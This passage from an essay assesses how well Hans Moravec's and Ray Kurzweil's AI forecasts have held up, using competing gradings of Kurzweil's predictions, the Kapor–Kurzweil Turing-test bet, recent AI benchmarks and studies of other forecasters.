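By the end of 2026, AI could do much of the harder work in mathematics. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported perfect scores for two companies' AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In November, researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of AI. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample.

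Robots lag well behind, as the picture implies. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions, notes that language models write, code and reason well while robotics "remains confined to the factory". That is slightly overstated, since driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The gap may also be starting to close. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its separate robotics team as its general models began to run robots.

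Moravec misjudged social interaction. He grouped it with locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the hardest abilities for computers to match, but computers could hold a fluent conversation long before they could clear a table. Written conversation leaves out faces, gestures and tone of voice, so computers may still not match people in those parts of social interaction. Still, a great many people came to use machines as companions and advisers through text alone.

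Moravec's flood metaphor is less impressive as a forecast for chess and arithmetic, because computers had already mastered both when he proposed it. Its good forecast was that computers would master mathematics well before physical skill. His predicted generations of robots implied something closer to the opposite, with humanlike reasoning arriving last, in robots that already had capable bodies. Anyone judging whether Moravec was right about the order of progress therefore has to specify which account they mean.

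### Two gradings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He combined the first two groups to get his figure of 86 percent correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had outside volunteers grade the forecasts in 2013. He divided the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked them to rate the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people made 531 judgments.

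| Judgment on the predictions for 2009 | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 14% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 29% |

The volunteers accepted about 42 percent of the statements they rated, or half excluding undecided judgments. Armstrong thought this was quite good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

Much of the gap between 42 and 86 percent comes from different grading standards. Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was likely to come true within a year or two. Many of his predictions also concern how people will use a technology. For example, he expected that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software existed by then, but most people still typed, so a grader who checks whether the technology existed will be much more generous than one who checks whether most people used it.

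Even a numerical prediction can be judged right or wrong depending on what is measured. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 personal computer to do about a trillion calculations a second in 2009. A computer with a $300 graphics card could do that, at least on work that suited the card, but its main processor fell short by a factor of ten or more.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. More than half of their judgments were "false", the lowest rating. Kurzweil had expected that displays built into glasses and contact lenses would be in common use, and that a $4,000 computer would match his estimate of the brain's computing speed. The graphics cards that $4,000 bought in 2019 were roughly 50 times too slow, using 16-bit arithmetic.

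His forecasts therefore did worse over twenty years than over ten, and he mostly expected too much, even though his main claim is that other people underestimate the pace of change. But some of the failed predictions were only late. He expected people in 2019 to talk to computers in ordinary language and to form relationships with automated personalities. Both were uncommon that year but familiar by 2026. Grading predictions only as true or false doesn't distinguish those that came true a few years late from those that may never come true.

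Neither percentage measures skill by itself, because a forecaster can raise the score by adding safe predictions, such as that computers will get smaller. A fairer test would compare Kurzweil with someone who had simply extended the trends of 1999. Another would use probabilities. If a forecaster gives 90 percent to each of a hundred statements, about ninety should come true. Kurzweil rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can run that check on his predictions. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* credits Moravec with foreseeing camera phones, navigation software and virtual assistants, but without dates, so these predictions show imagination but can't be used to judge his timing.

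### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and on experience that nobody can fully put into words.

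The two men agreed on strict rules:

1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece.
2. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
3. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much easier version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Students and paid online participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose the one they thought was human. If they could not tell the two apart, they would choose the program 50 percent of the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person, and 36 percent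 of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test as most people understand it, four years before Kurzweil's date. It did not meet the conditions of the bet, which requires interviews 24 times as long, so that a judge has time to check whether a candidate remembers, learns and stays consistent. The large effect of the instructions also suggests that the short test measures how well a model plays a character at least as much as how well it thinks.

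According to Huxiu, Moravec was surprised that neural networks passed the Turing test so quickly, because he thought they copied the outward form of a brain that nobody understood. He had worked on the same corridor as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of these networks, but had not taken the idea seriously.

### How much paid work AI can do

A test of conversation is a poor measure of human-level AI if the term means the range of intellectual work a person can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested work directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for two slightly older models.

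Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports less impressive results. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of the way to it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. However, two of them matched a contractor at analyzing a data centre.

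These results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a clear brief and a finished product, while Epoch AI's staff also have to decide what is worth doing. Human-level AI, by the demanding definition, had not arrived by December 2026. But a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months makes 2029 a much more reasonable date than it seemed in 1999, when Kurzweil first gave it. AI could match people at intellectual work before 2040, Moravec's date, while a robot that can do everything a person does could take longer.

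### What a correct date would prove

A forecaster can get the right date from wrong numbers if the errors cancel. If someone underestimates both the computing power needed to match the brain and the budget for the computer by a factor of 100, the first error makes the predicted date 6.6 doublings too early and the second makes it 6.6 doublings too late. The date is then right whatever the doubling time.

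If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's date will be right, but his calculation will not describe how AI was built. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match a brain around 2023 and left about six years for the software. Hardware turned out far more expensive than he expected, which should have delayed AI, but developers sped it up by spending billions of dollars instead of thousands. Much of that money went to training their models, a cost that his estimate of the brain's speed leaves out.

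Moravec has also assessed his own forecasts. According to Huxiu, he thinks AI is broadly on schedule but admits he made a major mistake about how it would work. He had expected engineers to build advanced AI from modules designed for particular abilities, with permitted and forbidden behaviour written in. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, and he now doubts that people will be able to control them as he had imagined.

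For *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro suggested asking him which part of his forecast was "genuinely right" and which was "accidentally right". His early hardware forecasts can reasonably be called genuinely right, because they named a speed, a price and a deadline, and several came true. The same isn't true of the $1,000 budget, because the most capable AI came from some of the most expensive computers ever built.

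### The record of other forecasters

When many people make forecasts, some will be right by luck. In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, but more than a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to seem important but too far off for anyone to check soon.

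They also reported that experts' predicted dates looked no different from other people's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this comparison was based on a spreadsheet error, and both of them agreed. The study still shows how much forecasters disagreed, but it gives no good evidence that expertise is useless.

Moravec and Kurzweil do not fit the 15-to-25-year pattern, since Moravec looked up to fifty years ahead in 1988 and Kurzweil looked thirty years ahead in 1999. They also kept their dates, although Moravec had abandoned several earlier ones in the 1970s and 1980s. People can therefore check the forecasts in 2029 and 2040, which would be impossible if the two had always said "twenty years from now".

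Some people also suspect that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each expected this to happen at about the time he turned seventy. The idea became known as the Maes–Garreau law.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a strict form of the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. They compared each predicted date with the year in which the forecaster could expect to die. The two should be close if the law is true, but many predictions fell well before that year and many well after it. A looser version, that most forecasters expect AI within their lifetimes, is harder to interpret because a 45-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years will usually satisfy it, whatever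 the reason for the prediction.

Moravec and Kurzweil were both born in 1948, so Moravec would be 91 for most of 2040 and Kurzweil 81 in 2029. Huxiu reports that Moravec never expected to live long enough to upload his mind, even in the 1990s, and no longer wants to. Kurzweil has a more obvious personal stake, since he has written books on staying alive until medicine can reverse ageing. But he has kept his 2029 date for more than a quarter of a century. He also published the trend and the brain estimate behind it, so critics can check his numbers without guessing at his motives.
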